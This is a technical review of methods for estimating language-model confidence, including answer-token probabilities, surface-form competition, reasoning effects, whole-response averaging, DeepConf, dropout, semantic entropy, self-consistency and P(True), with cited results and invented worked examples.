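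The longer the reply, the less its average entropy reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B reason through GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, in replies averaging 602 tokens. The average entropy over a whole reply was within 0.0005 nats of the average over its non-answer tokens but 0.1695 nats from the entropy at the answer token, so it mostly measures how fluent the text is.

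Another mistake is to score the reference answer instead of the model's own. When Kim and Kang tried this, the average token score fell from 0.732 to 0.273, but AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. The reference answer's average score was 0.460 when the model had answered correctly and 0.105 when it hadn't. The better ranking is useless in practice because anyone who has the reference answer can grade the reply directly.

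*Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) scores the whole reply without extracting the answer. It averages the token probabilities within each word, then averages each pair of neighboring words, and uses the lowest pair average as the score. The lowest pair may have nothing to do with the answer, though. In the Canberra reply, it could easily be "planned city".

### Competition between wordings

Even with the right tokens, a low score doesn't have to mean that the model is unsure of the fact. Suppose that it can finish the sentence "The capital of Australia is" in four ways (invented numbers):

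| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.55 |
| the city of Canberra | 0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.10 |
| the city of Sydney | 0.05 |

The same model can get very different scores for the same answer, depending on how it words the reply. Canberra has a total probability of 0.85, but a reply that names it directly scores only 0.55. If the model instead writes "the city of Canberra" and the extractor takes the last word, the score is 0.30/0.35, or 0.86, because the model had already chosen its wording by the time it reached the name.

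Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* and studied its effect on multiple-choice tests that score the text of each option. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". The model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, leaving less for "whirlpool bath". In another, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when the other option is "U.S. of A."

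Their remedy divides the probability of an option y after the question x by its probability after a short generic phrase from the same kind of task, such as "the answer is:":

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

This ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer's exact wording, so an answer is no longer scored lower just because its wording is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA's science questions and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, but fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy. The ratio can be greater than 1, so it can be used to choose an option but not as a confidence score.

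Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition in COPA, a test of cause and effect, by moving the options into the prompt and scoring the same final sentence each time. In one example, replacing "it was 3 AM" with "it was 3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original format but left it at about −12 in the flipped one. They conclude that competition was the main reason raw probability performed poorly. Their accuracy figures only partly support this, since flipping the test raised raw-probability accuracy for four of eight model sizes and lowered it for three, including the largest.

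*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a way to measure the competition. For each listed answer ℓ, let G_ℓ be the set of all wordings with the same meaning. The amount of competition is

$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{\ell}\left(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\right)$$

In the invented example, if the listed answers are "Canberra" and "Sydney", the unlisted wordings have a total probability of 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. Competition from unlisted wordings can't change which answer is chosen if their total is smaller than the top answer's lead. Canberra leads by 0.45, so it would still be chosen, but its confidence is 0.55 when it should be 0.85. A model can therefore pass an accuracy test while its answer-token scores are far too low.

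### Why scores approach 1 after written reasoning

Written reasoning pushes scores the other way. The probability of an answer token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own reasoning. For a question q, a line of reasoning r and an answer a, the overall probability of the answer is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

A single reply only gives P(a | q, r) for the reasoning that the model happened to write. Suppose that 80% of its lines of reasoning favor Canberra and 20% favor Sydney, and that the model then gives the favored city a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of Canberra is 0.79, but the replies show 0.99 for their own answers, even when the answer is Sydney.

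Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B in thinking mode solved 81.0% of the problems in GSMHard, a harder version of GSM8K. The ECE of its answer tokens was 0.190, equal to its error rate, as it would be if every answer had a score of 1. Averaging confidence over the whole response gave a lower ECE for every model and dataset they tried.

*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models' direct answers on MMLU with their answers after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made the models more confident on average, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. ECE got worse for five models and slightly better for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On the questions where a model chose the same option both ways, accuracy was identical by construction, but ECE got worse for all seven models, rising from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B. The probabilities may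 still carry some information about correctness after reasoning. In one wrong answer, the chosen letter had a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning, but this is a single hand-picked case.

Bahuguna measured the gap in log-probability between the letter that Qwen2.5-7B chose and the next most likely letter, using 64 replies to each GPQA question. Among replies that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, the median gap was at least 20.4 nats, which makes the chosen letter more than 700 million times as likely as the runner-up. Across questions, the share of gaps above 10 nats was 5.9 percentage points higher among correct replies than among incorrect ones (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). Among replies to the same question, there was no clear difference (−1.4 points, −5.0 to 2.2). You therefore can't use the gap to choose between conflicting replies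 to a question, at least for this model, the only one for which Bahuguna could complete the test.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, and fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals. For the 8B model, the coefficient on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. For the 32B model, it was negative in both modes. The negative 8B coefficient doesn't establish Althoubi's claim that higher confidence predicts a wrong answer once the model has reasoned, because the formula includes five other related signals and log-probability might not have a negative relationship with correctness by itself.

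One possible fix is to read the probability a little earlier. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) stops the model at 95% of its reasoning, asks for its current answer in a fixed format, and reads the option probabilities there, though the model has usually settled on an answer by that point. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that a model's preference can stabilize before it writes the answer, even when the answer is wrong. In eight such cases, the preference stabilized an average of about 19 tokens before the answer.

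Reasoning also makes it hard to compare token probabilities with the confidence a model states in words. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a planned comparison of their ECEs ran into a problem because the answer often appears in the reasoning before the model formally gives it. Reasoning seems to be less of a problem for stated confidence. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that stated confidence was better calibrated in reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings.

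### The same answer after different prompts

Any text before the answer can change its score, and reasoning is an extreme case. Kim and Kang measured how much the score changes when only the prompt changes. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, which gives 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model gave a short guess and a stated probability in a single reply, without reasoning first. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities with different texts placed before the answer.

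The mean token score was 0.149 when the answer followed only the question and "Answer:", and 0.732 when it followed the full prompt that had produced it. The same change raised the token score's AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it ranked answers better than the token score did with the bare question, but worse than the token score did with the full prompt. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations under AUROC and in 8 under ECE, counting only the reversals that the 95% intervals support.

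The token score went from mostly too low to always too high, so the ECE reversals depended on accuracy. The full prompt gave the better-calibrated token score in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model got more than half of the answers right, and in none where it got fewer than half right.

The two prompts differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang added the parts one at a time. They also varied the marker at the start of the model's reply, just before the answer:

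| Prompt | Mean score after "Answer:" | Mean score after "Guess:" | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Asks for only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full prompt | 0.612 | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the difference came from asking for a short guess. Moving "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply barely changed AUROC, which went from 0.568 to 0.549. A likely reason is that different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. After a bare question, a chat model tends to start a full sentence, so the single word "Canberra" gets a low probability even if nearly all of the model's likely replies name that city. Results on multiple-choice versions of SciQ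 and MMLU fit this explanation. Even the simplest prompt for these asked for only a letter, and AUROC changed by just 0.043 on average. Which signal was better never changed under AUROC, but under ECE it clearly changed in one of the ten combinations.

Part of the higher score arises because the model chose the most likely tokens after the full prompt, and the answer is scored after that same prompt. Kim and Kang compared these answers with those the same models gave to the same questions under the short-guess prompt. The two sets had almost the same average score after the bare question, but the answers produced under the full prompt scored 0.187 higher after that prompt. A threshold set on a model's own answers will therefore be too strict for answers from elsewhere.

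The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, up to Qwen2.5-72B. It was weaker in base models, where the full prompt improved AUROC in only 9 of 20 combinations. Kim and Kang didn't test closed models, long answers or replies with reasoning.

Stated confidence has its own weaknesses. When a model was given a trivia answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct, it gave the dataset's main spelling of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form, but gave a correct answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one.

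They recommend that anyone comparing the two signals report:

- the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer;
- that the token score and the correctness label both refer to the model's own answer;
- the full text before the answer when reading its probability, including the chat template, and where the answer starts;
- how they combined the token probabilities;
- the grading rule and the answer format;
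- a ranking metric such as AUROC next to ECE;
- the ECE estimator and its bins;
- intervals for the difference between the signals, naming a winner only where the intervals support one;
- the source and exact wording of any answer that they supplied for the model to rate.

No prompt is a neutral baseline for measuring an answer's probability. For a system that decides whether to show its own answer, Kim and Kang advise measuring the answer's probability after the prompt that produced it. That probability ranked answers better than the one measured after the bare question.

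### What this means for older comparisons

Earlier studies disagree about whether stated confidence or the model's probabilities are the better signal. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by repeated sampling, while Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities did better on less common questions. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 such studies, which used 15 probability-based methods. The papers fully specify the text before the answer for 11 of them. By Kim and Kang's reconstruction, nine methods used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and six used one that did. They chose the studies by hand and one person did the rating, so these counts don't show how common each practice is.

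Different prompts could explain some of the disagreement, but the studies also used different models, questions and metrics. If a paper doesn't give the prompt, readers can't tell whether the same signal would be better under another one, even if they know the prompt didn't ask for confidence. Kim and Kang compared two prompts that didn't ask for confidence, one with the short-guess instruction and one without, and the better signal clearly changed in four combinations under ECE and three under AUROC.

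## Averaging probability over the whole response

A system that uses only the probabilities of the answer tokens first has to find those tokens. When the answer follows written reasoning, their probabilities are often close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Averaging over every token in the response avoids the search and includes the reasoning, where probabilities may be lower. But most of those tokens have little to do with whether the answer is right.

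### From a product to an average

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, T is its number of tokens and p_t is the probability of token t. Each p_t is at most 1, so extra tokens can never raise this sequence probability. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token response has a sequence probability of 0.60 and a 100-token response has 0.006. A fixed threshold on sequence probability would therefore reject nearly all long responses.

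Length normalization removes the penalty by taking the T-th root of this product. The result is the same geometric mean as for answer tokens, but over the whole response:

$$c_{\text{geo}} = P(y \mid x)^{1/T}$$

Both responses now score 0.95. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, is the reciprocal of the geometric mean, so the response with the lowest perplexity also has the highest geometric mean.

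The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by T. It is never lower than the geometric mean, and a single improbable token affects it less. With five tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.83 and the geometric mean is 0.46.

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital with these token probabilities (invented numbers):

| The | capital | of | Australia | is | Canberra |
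|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.40 |

The product is 0.33, the geometric mean is 0.83 (a perplexity of 1.20) and the arithmetic mean is 0.87, while the probability of the answer token, "Canberra", is 0.40. The first five words would be the same whichever city came next, but they make up five sixths of the average. If the model had given "Canberra" a probability of 0.99, the geometric mean would have been 0.97, so serious doubt about the city lowers the score by only 0.14.

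Adding routine words makes an uncertain token affect the average even less. If the reply goes on to call Canberra a planned city, using ten more tokens at 0.98 each, the geometric mean rises to 0.92 and the arithmetic mean to 0.94, although the probability assigned to the city has not changed. The product falls to 0.27. In a 600-token solution, lowering one token from 0.99 to 0.40 would reduce the geometric mean by only about 0.15%.

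An average can still work if the uncertainty is spread across several tokens. For example, a model that is getting a math problem wrong might assign slightly lower probability to the tokens in many of its steps.

### Calibration on arithmetic problems

Ma and colleagues tested this by computing each mean over the whole response and over the answer tokens alone, which gives four scores. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of arithmetic word problems: GSM8K, GSMHard and SVAMP. The models wrote out their steps before the final answer. The table shows the ECE of three scores on two of the datasets.

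| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Whole response, arithmetic | Whole response, geometric | Answer tokens, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.725 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.304 |
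| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 0.938 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.298 |

The arithmetic mean over the whole response had a lower ECE than either answer-token score in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues report the same result for the geometric mean, but their figures contain two small exceptions, both on SVAMP.

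On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's answer-token ECE equals its error rate (0.042), as it did on GSMHard. The ECE on GSM8K is low only because the model is usually right.

Ma and colleagues think the whole-response average contains information about which answers are wrong. They plotted the running average of token probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The curves for right and wrong answers overlap at first, because many responses open with the same phrases. Later the average tends to rise in responses that end correctly and fall in those that don't. They conclude that small differences in probability accumulate over the reasoning.

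### Whether the average separates right from wrong

The ECE figures are weak evidence for that conclusion because they depend heavily on how hard the dataset is. If a score is too high throughout, its average equals the accuracy plus the ECE. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, this gives an average score of about 0.90 on GSM8K, 0.91 on GSMHard and 0.89 on SVAMP, although its accuracy was 65%, 32% and 73%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average stays between 0.89 and 0.90 while accuracy ranges from 26% to 82%. The score barely changes with the dataset's difficulty, so it looks calibrated when the model's accuracy happens to be close to 90%.

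The same problem affects the comparison between the two means. The geometric mean had the lower ECE in 11 of the 15 combinations, and Ma and colleagues suggest that occasional improbable steps are evidence of a wrong answer. But the geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and lowering the scores by any method would reduce ECE where they are too high.

Ma and colleagues don't report AUROC, but their Brier scores allow a partial check of whether the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a constant score equal to the model's accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.824 × 0.176 = 0.145. The arithmetic mean over the response has a Brier score of 0.131, so it separates them to some extent. On GSMHard its Brier score is 0.416, much worse than the constant's 0.228. Most of the gap comes from the level of the scores, because an ECE of 0.457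 adds at least 0.457², or 0.209, to the Brier score. Subtracting 0.209 from 0.416 leaves 0.207, which is below the constant's 0.228, so the mean seems to have some ranking information on GSMHard too.

Other studies measured the ranking directly. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Qwen and Gemma models on four sets of competition math problems. Three whole-response scores (the two means and one that uses entropy) had average AUROCs of 0.727 to 0.738 and average ECEs of 0.327 to 0.424.

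Those ECEs aren't comparable with Ma and colleagues' figures, because Li and colleagues calculated the metrics on repeated subsamples that must have contained a much larger share of wrong answers than the full set, probably about half. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 76.1% of the MATH-500 problems, so even giving every answer a score of 1 would produce an ECE of only 0.239, but the ECE reported for the arithmetic mean is 0.453. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of wrong answers.

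The whole-response score did less well in Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They ran nine reasoning models on two math datasets and six of the models on three question-answering datasets. Over the 36 combinations, the geometric mean had these average results:

| Tokens used | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
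| Whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Answer tokens only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |

Averaging over the whole response did better on all three measures, though only slightly on AUROC. Its ECE was 0.102 on math and 0.293 on question answering, and the ECE rose as the models' accuracy fell.

The whole-response average thus ranks a right answer above a wrong one about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, which is clearly better than chance but too weak to rely on for individual answers. The average is also poorly calibrated, which is a separate problem, and Ma and colleagues found that fitting a correction to graded answers removes much of that error.

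### Length can be informative

Length normalization assumes that a response's length is unrelated to its correctness. *TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 existing confidence scores on the same Qwen2.5-7B answers to four question sets. The logarithm of the plain sequence probability averaged an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.719 for its length-normalized version and 0.716 for the arithmetic mean.

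Most of the gap came from MLQA, a multilingual question set, where the plain sequence probability scored 0.812 and the normalized version 0.694. On TruthfulQA, both scored 0.619. This suggests that longer answers to some of these questions were more often wrong, so penalizing length helped the ranking. Length was also the most useful feature in a score that Xu and colleagues trained on several signals. Removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.757, while removing any other feature lowered it by at most 0.006.

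The plain sequence probability still needs correction before it can be used as a confidence score, because a long response can be right and have a probability of almost zero. Its advantage may also disappear on problems that take many steps to solve correctly.

### Weighting tokens by relevance

If routine words dilute the doubt, one remedy is to give them less weight:

$$c_{\text{rel}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,w_t}$$

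Equal weights of 1/T give the geometric mean again. In the invented reply, a weight of 0.75 on "Canberra" and 0.05 on each of the other five words gives a score of 0.50, compared with 0.83 for equal weights and 0.40 for the answer token alone. The weights are hard to choose without knowing what the answer should be.

TokenSAR and MARS, two methods from 2024, give more weight to the parts of a response that contribute more to its meaning. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, they had average AUROCs of 0.739 and 0.754, better than the unweighted geometric mean but no better than the plain sequence probability. The benefit depended on the task. TokenSAR raised AUROC from 0.778 to 0.841 on the arithmetic problems of SVAMP but lowered it from 0.694 to 0.659 on MLQA.

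UQAC, a 2025 method, selects the relevant reasoning tokens by tracing the model's attention weights back from the answer, then multiplies the selected tokens' probabilities. Attention weights determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Li and colleagues tested whether those probabilities matter by keeping UQAC's selection but replacing each selected probability with the average token probability of the whole response. Average ECE fell from 0.308 to 0.236. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5 models, even using one constant for all responses to a dataset generally gave better calibration than the original UQAC. Much of UQAC's gain in calibration therefore seems to come from how many tokens it selects, since multiplying more factors gives a lower score. UQAC also ranked answers worse than the plain averages did.

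Li and colleagues count a different set of tokens. They run a second, usually smaller model over the finished response and count the positions where the two models' next-token probabilities differ strongly. One version of their score adds 4 to this count and raises the average token probability to that power. With an average probability of 0.95, a response with no such positions scores 0.81 and one with ten scores 0.49.

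This version had an average AUROC of 0.808, well above the 0.727 to 0.738 of the plain averages. Its average ECE of 0.132 is less impressive than it looks, because a constant score of 0.5 would have an ECE near zero if half the answers in the subsamples were wrong.

### The least confident stretch

Other methods score a response by the part where the model was least sure. In the invented reply, the lowest token probability is 0.40, and the lowest average over two neighboring words is 0.69, for "is Canberra". Neither number changes if the model adds a confident sentence.

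Xu and colleagues found that among responses with similar average uncertainty, those with a sharp local peak were wrong much more often. But scoring a response only by its most uncertain part didn't help much. The lowest token probability had an average AUROC of 0.717, almost the same as the mean. The most uncertain window, measured by entropy, had an average AUROC of 0.754, slightly below the plain sequence probability. Combining that window with two other signals raised the AUROC to 0.772, so the peak adds information to the other signals but doesn't replace them.

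*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) averages only the least likely tokens in a response, on the grounds that many of the likely ones are generic. Its rankings hardly changed when it used the average log-probability of the whole response instead (correlation 0.983).

The best-known local method is DeepConf, from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Deep Think with Confidence*. It doesn't use the probability of the token that the model chose. At each position i it takes the k most likely tokens and averages their negative log-probabilities:

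$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

This score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very low log-probabilities. With k = 2, an even split gives 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. The score can be greater than 1, so it isn't a probability.

DeepConf averages these values over sliding windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens. A solution's score can be its lowest window average, the mean of its lowest 10% of window averages, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens (tail confidence). The method generates many solutions to the same problem, keeps those with the highest scores, and takes a vote weighted by the scores.

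Fu, Wang and colleagues tested this on mathematics contests with 512 solutions per problem. The table compares ordinary majority voting with a weighted vote among the 10% of solutions that had the highest tail confidence:

| Model | Contest | Majority vote | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% |
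| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The drop for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT shows the risk of keeping only the most confident solutions, since some can be confidently wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues call this a key limitation. The gains also don't show how much looking at a local stretch helps by itself, because the main comparison uses the whole-solution average only to weight votes, not to discard solutions. Used this way, the average gave almost the same accuracy as a majority vote.

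Unlike a whole-response average, a local score is available before the response is finished. DeepConf can therefore stop a solution as soon as a window's score falls below a threshold set from 16 complete solutions to the same problem. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this cut generated tokens by 84.7%, with an accuracy of 97.9% compared with 97.1% for majority voting.

The accuracy gains seem to need many solutions per question. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 and found that DeepConf-style scores barely changed the results of majority voting, except when keeping only the top 10% left too few votes. Ten percent of 128 is about 13 solutions, compared with 51 in the original tests.

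None of these results concerns calibration. DeepConf compares solutions to the same problem, so its scores don't have to mean the same thing from one problem to the next. Ma and colleagues suggest that future work could turn local scores into calibrated probabilities.

### Disturbing the network with dropout

Ma and colleagues also tried to recover uncertainty from the answer tokens by using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and normally runs only during training.

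The model first answers with dropout off. The researchers then keep the response fixed and run the model over it several times with dropout on, recording the probabilities at each answer token. If the network is sure of a token, these should change little from run to run. BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) measures how much they change:

$$\mathrm{BALD}_j = H(\bar{P}_j) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_{t,j})$$

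Here T is the number of runs, P_{t,j} is the distribution at answer token j in run t, P̄_j is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy. The confidence is 1 − BALD, limited to the range from 0 to 1 and averaged over the answer tokens.

Suppose one run gives Canberra 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7 (invented numbers). The average distribution, 0.6 and 0.4, has an entropy of 0.67 nats, while the two runs have an average entropy of 0.47. BALD is therefore about 0.20 and the confidence about 0.80. If both runs had given 0.6 and 0.4, BALD would be 0 and the confidence 1, even though the model gave Sydney a 40% chance each time, because BALD measures only how much the runs disagree.

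On GSMHard, dropout had the lowest ECE of all the scores in the study for all five models, including a follow-up question about whether the answer was true. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.152, compared with 0.622 for the answer tokens. But Ma and colleagues chose the dropout rate for each model and dataset using 100 graded examples, and the choice had a large effect. These are the ECEs for Llama-3.1-8B on those examples:

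| Dropout rate | GSM8K | GSMHard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.159 | 0.308 |
| 0.15 | 0.510 | 0.143 |
| 0.20 | 0.576 | 0.141 |

More dropout causes more disagreement and so lowers the scores, which helps on a dataset the model usually gets wrong. Choosing the dropout rate therefore partly fits the score's level to the model's accuracy. On the GSMHard test questions, the dropout score had a worse Brier score than a constant score equal to the model's accuracy for four of the five models (0.252 compared with 0.228 for Llama-3.1-8B). The method also needs about five extra runs for each response and access to the network.

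### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Averaging and weighting don't solve the problem that different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, addresses it by sampling several answers to a question and grouping those with the same meaning. It is the entropy of the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{g} P(g \mid x)\log P(g \mid x)$$

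P(g | x) is the total probability of the answers in group g. The share of samples that fall in the group can approximate it. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. Zollo and colleagues use the same rule to compare answers. They give the question and both answers to a small model trained to recognize implication, and count the answers as equivalent only if the check succeeds in both directions. For the models they timed, one such check took at most 3% of the computation needed to generate a response.

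The four wordings in the earlier invented example, with probabilities 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, have an entropy of 1.07 nats. Grouping them by city gives Canberra 0.85 and Sydney 0.15, with an entropy of 0.42 nats. The difference of 0.65 nats is uncertainty about how to phrase the answer.

Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so the answers "Canberra" and "Sydney" would both get 0.42, although the model answers "Canberra" far more often. To score a particular answer, a system can use self-consistency, the share of samples that agree with that answer, which is about 0.85 for Canberra and 0.15 for Sydney.

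Zollo and colleagues measured self-consistency with 100 extra responses per question. Its average AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.655 for the whole-response geometric mean, and its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.197. Agreement between separate attempts was a much better guide to correctness than the probability of one attempt, but it took about 100 times as much computation. Self-consistency also fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. If 85 of 100 samples named Sydney, that wrong answer would get a confidence of 0.85.

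## Asking the model whether its answer is true

Sampling 100 answers to check one of them takes a lot of compute. It takes less to show the model the answer again and ask whether it is true, and this also judges the answer by its content rather than its wording. The score, P(True), is the probability the model then gives to "True".

### From many wordings to one question

The model first answers the question as usual. A second prompt then repeats the question, adds the reply as a "proposed answer", and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The evaluator reads the probabilities of the two options as the next token and normalizes them:

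$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}$$

In an invented example, the proposed answer is "Canberra", and the model gives option A (true) a probability of 0.72, option B (false) 0.18, and other tokens the remaining 0.10. Dividing A's probability by the total for A and B gives a P(True) of 0.72/0.90, or 0.80.

P(True) avoids splitting probability between wordings such as "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra", because the model judges an answer whose wording is already fixed, and there are only two possible verdicts. The wording could still affect P(True) somewhat, as it affected stated confidence in Kim and Kang's tests.

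Papers differ in how they read the two tokens' probabilities. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for the single word "True" or "False" and normalizes as above. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) takes the probability of option A from the 20 most likely tokens without normalizing, which would give 0.72 in the example. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of each word's variants, such as "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space. As with option letters, normalizing hides a low total probability on the two options.

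### The original experiments

Kadavath and colleagues first tested this on answers that people had written. They took the right option and a random wrong one from each multiple-choice question in BIG-Bench, and asked their base models separately whether each was true. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

They then asked the models about answers the models had generated themselves. The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K, arithmetic problems, the HumanEval programming problems and Lambada, a test of filling in a missing word. These answers were harder to judge, and without examples from the same test, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated, although it still separated right answers from wrong ones. A model's own mistakes may be hard to catch because they tend to be answers it gives a high probability.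 In support of this, models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models.

Putting 20 graded examples from the same test in the prompt made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but did little for AUROC. The good calibration therefore depended on having some labeled data for the task, even though the method involves no training.

Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. For the Canberra question, the prompt might list Canberra, Sydney, Canberra, Canberra and Melbourne as "brainstormed ideas" and then ask whether Canberra is correct. This clearly improved scores on the three short-answer tasks, but less so on GSM8K and HumanEval, possibly because agreement is harder to see in long answers. The larger models often wrote several different programs that all worked, so a difference between programs is weak evidence that any one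 of them is wrong.

Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. The Brier scores are harder to compare across sizes because the small models got almost every GSM8K and HumanEval problem wrong, so they could score well just by giving every answer a P(True) near 0.

### Comparison with answer-token scores

Ma and colleagues tested P(True) on newer, post-trained models, using the same math problems from their comparison of whole-response averages. The table shows ECE for the answer tokens, standard P(True), and an in-place version that takes less compute.

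| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Answer tokens | Standard P(True) | In-place P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.465 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.218 | 0.055 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.725 | 0.251 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.304 | 0.315 | 0.270 |
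| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.637 | 0.634 | 0.608 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.298 | 0.285 | 0.287 |

Standard P(True) was much better calibrated than the answer-token probabilities for the two Llama models, especially on the hard set. For the other three models, the two scores never differed by more than 0.013. These models seem to rate nearly all their own answers as true. Assuming Qwen3-4B's scores on GSMHard were consistently too high, they averaged about 0.99, even though 30% of its answers were wrong.

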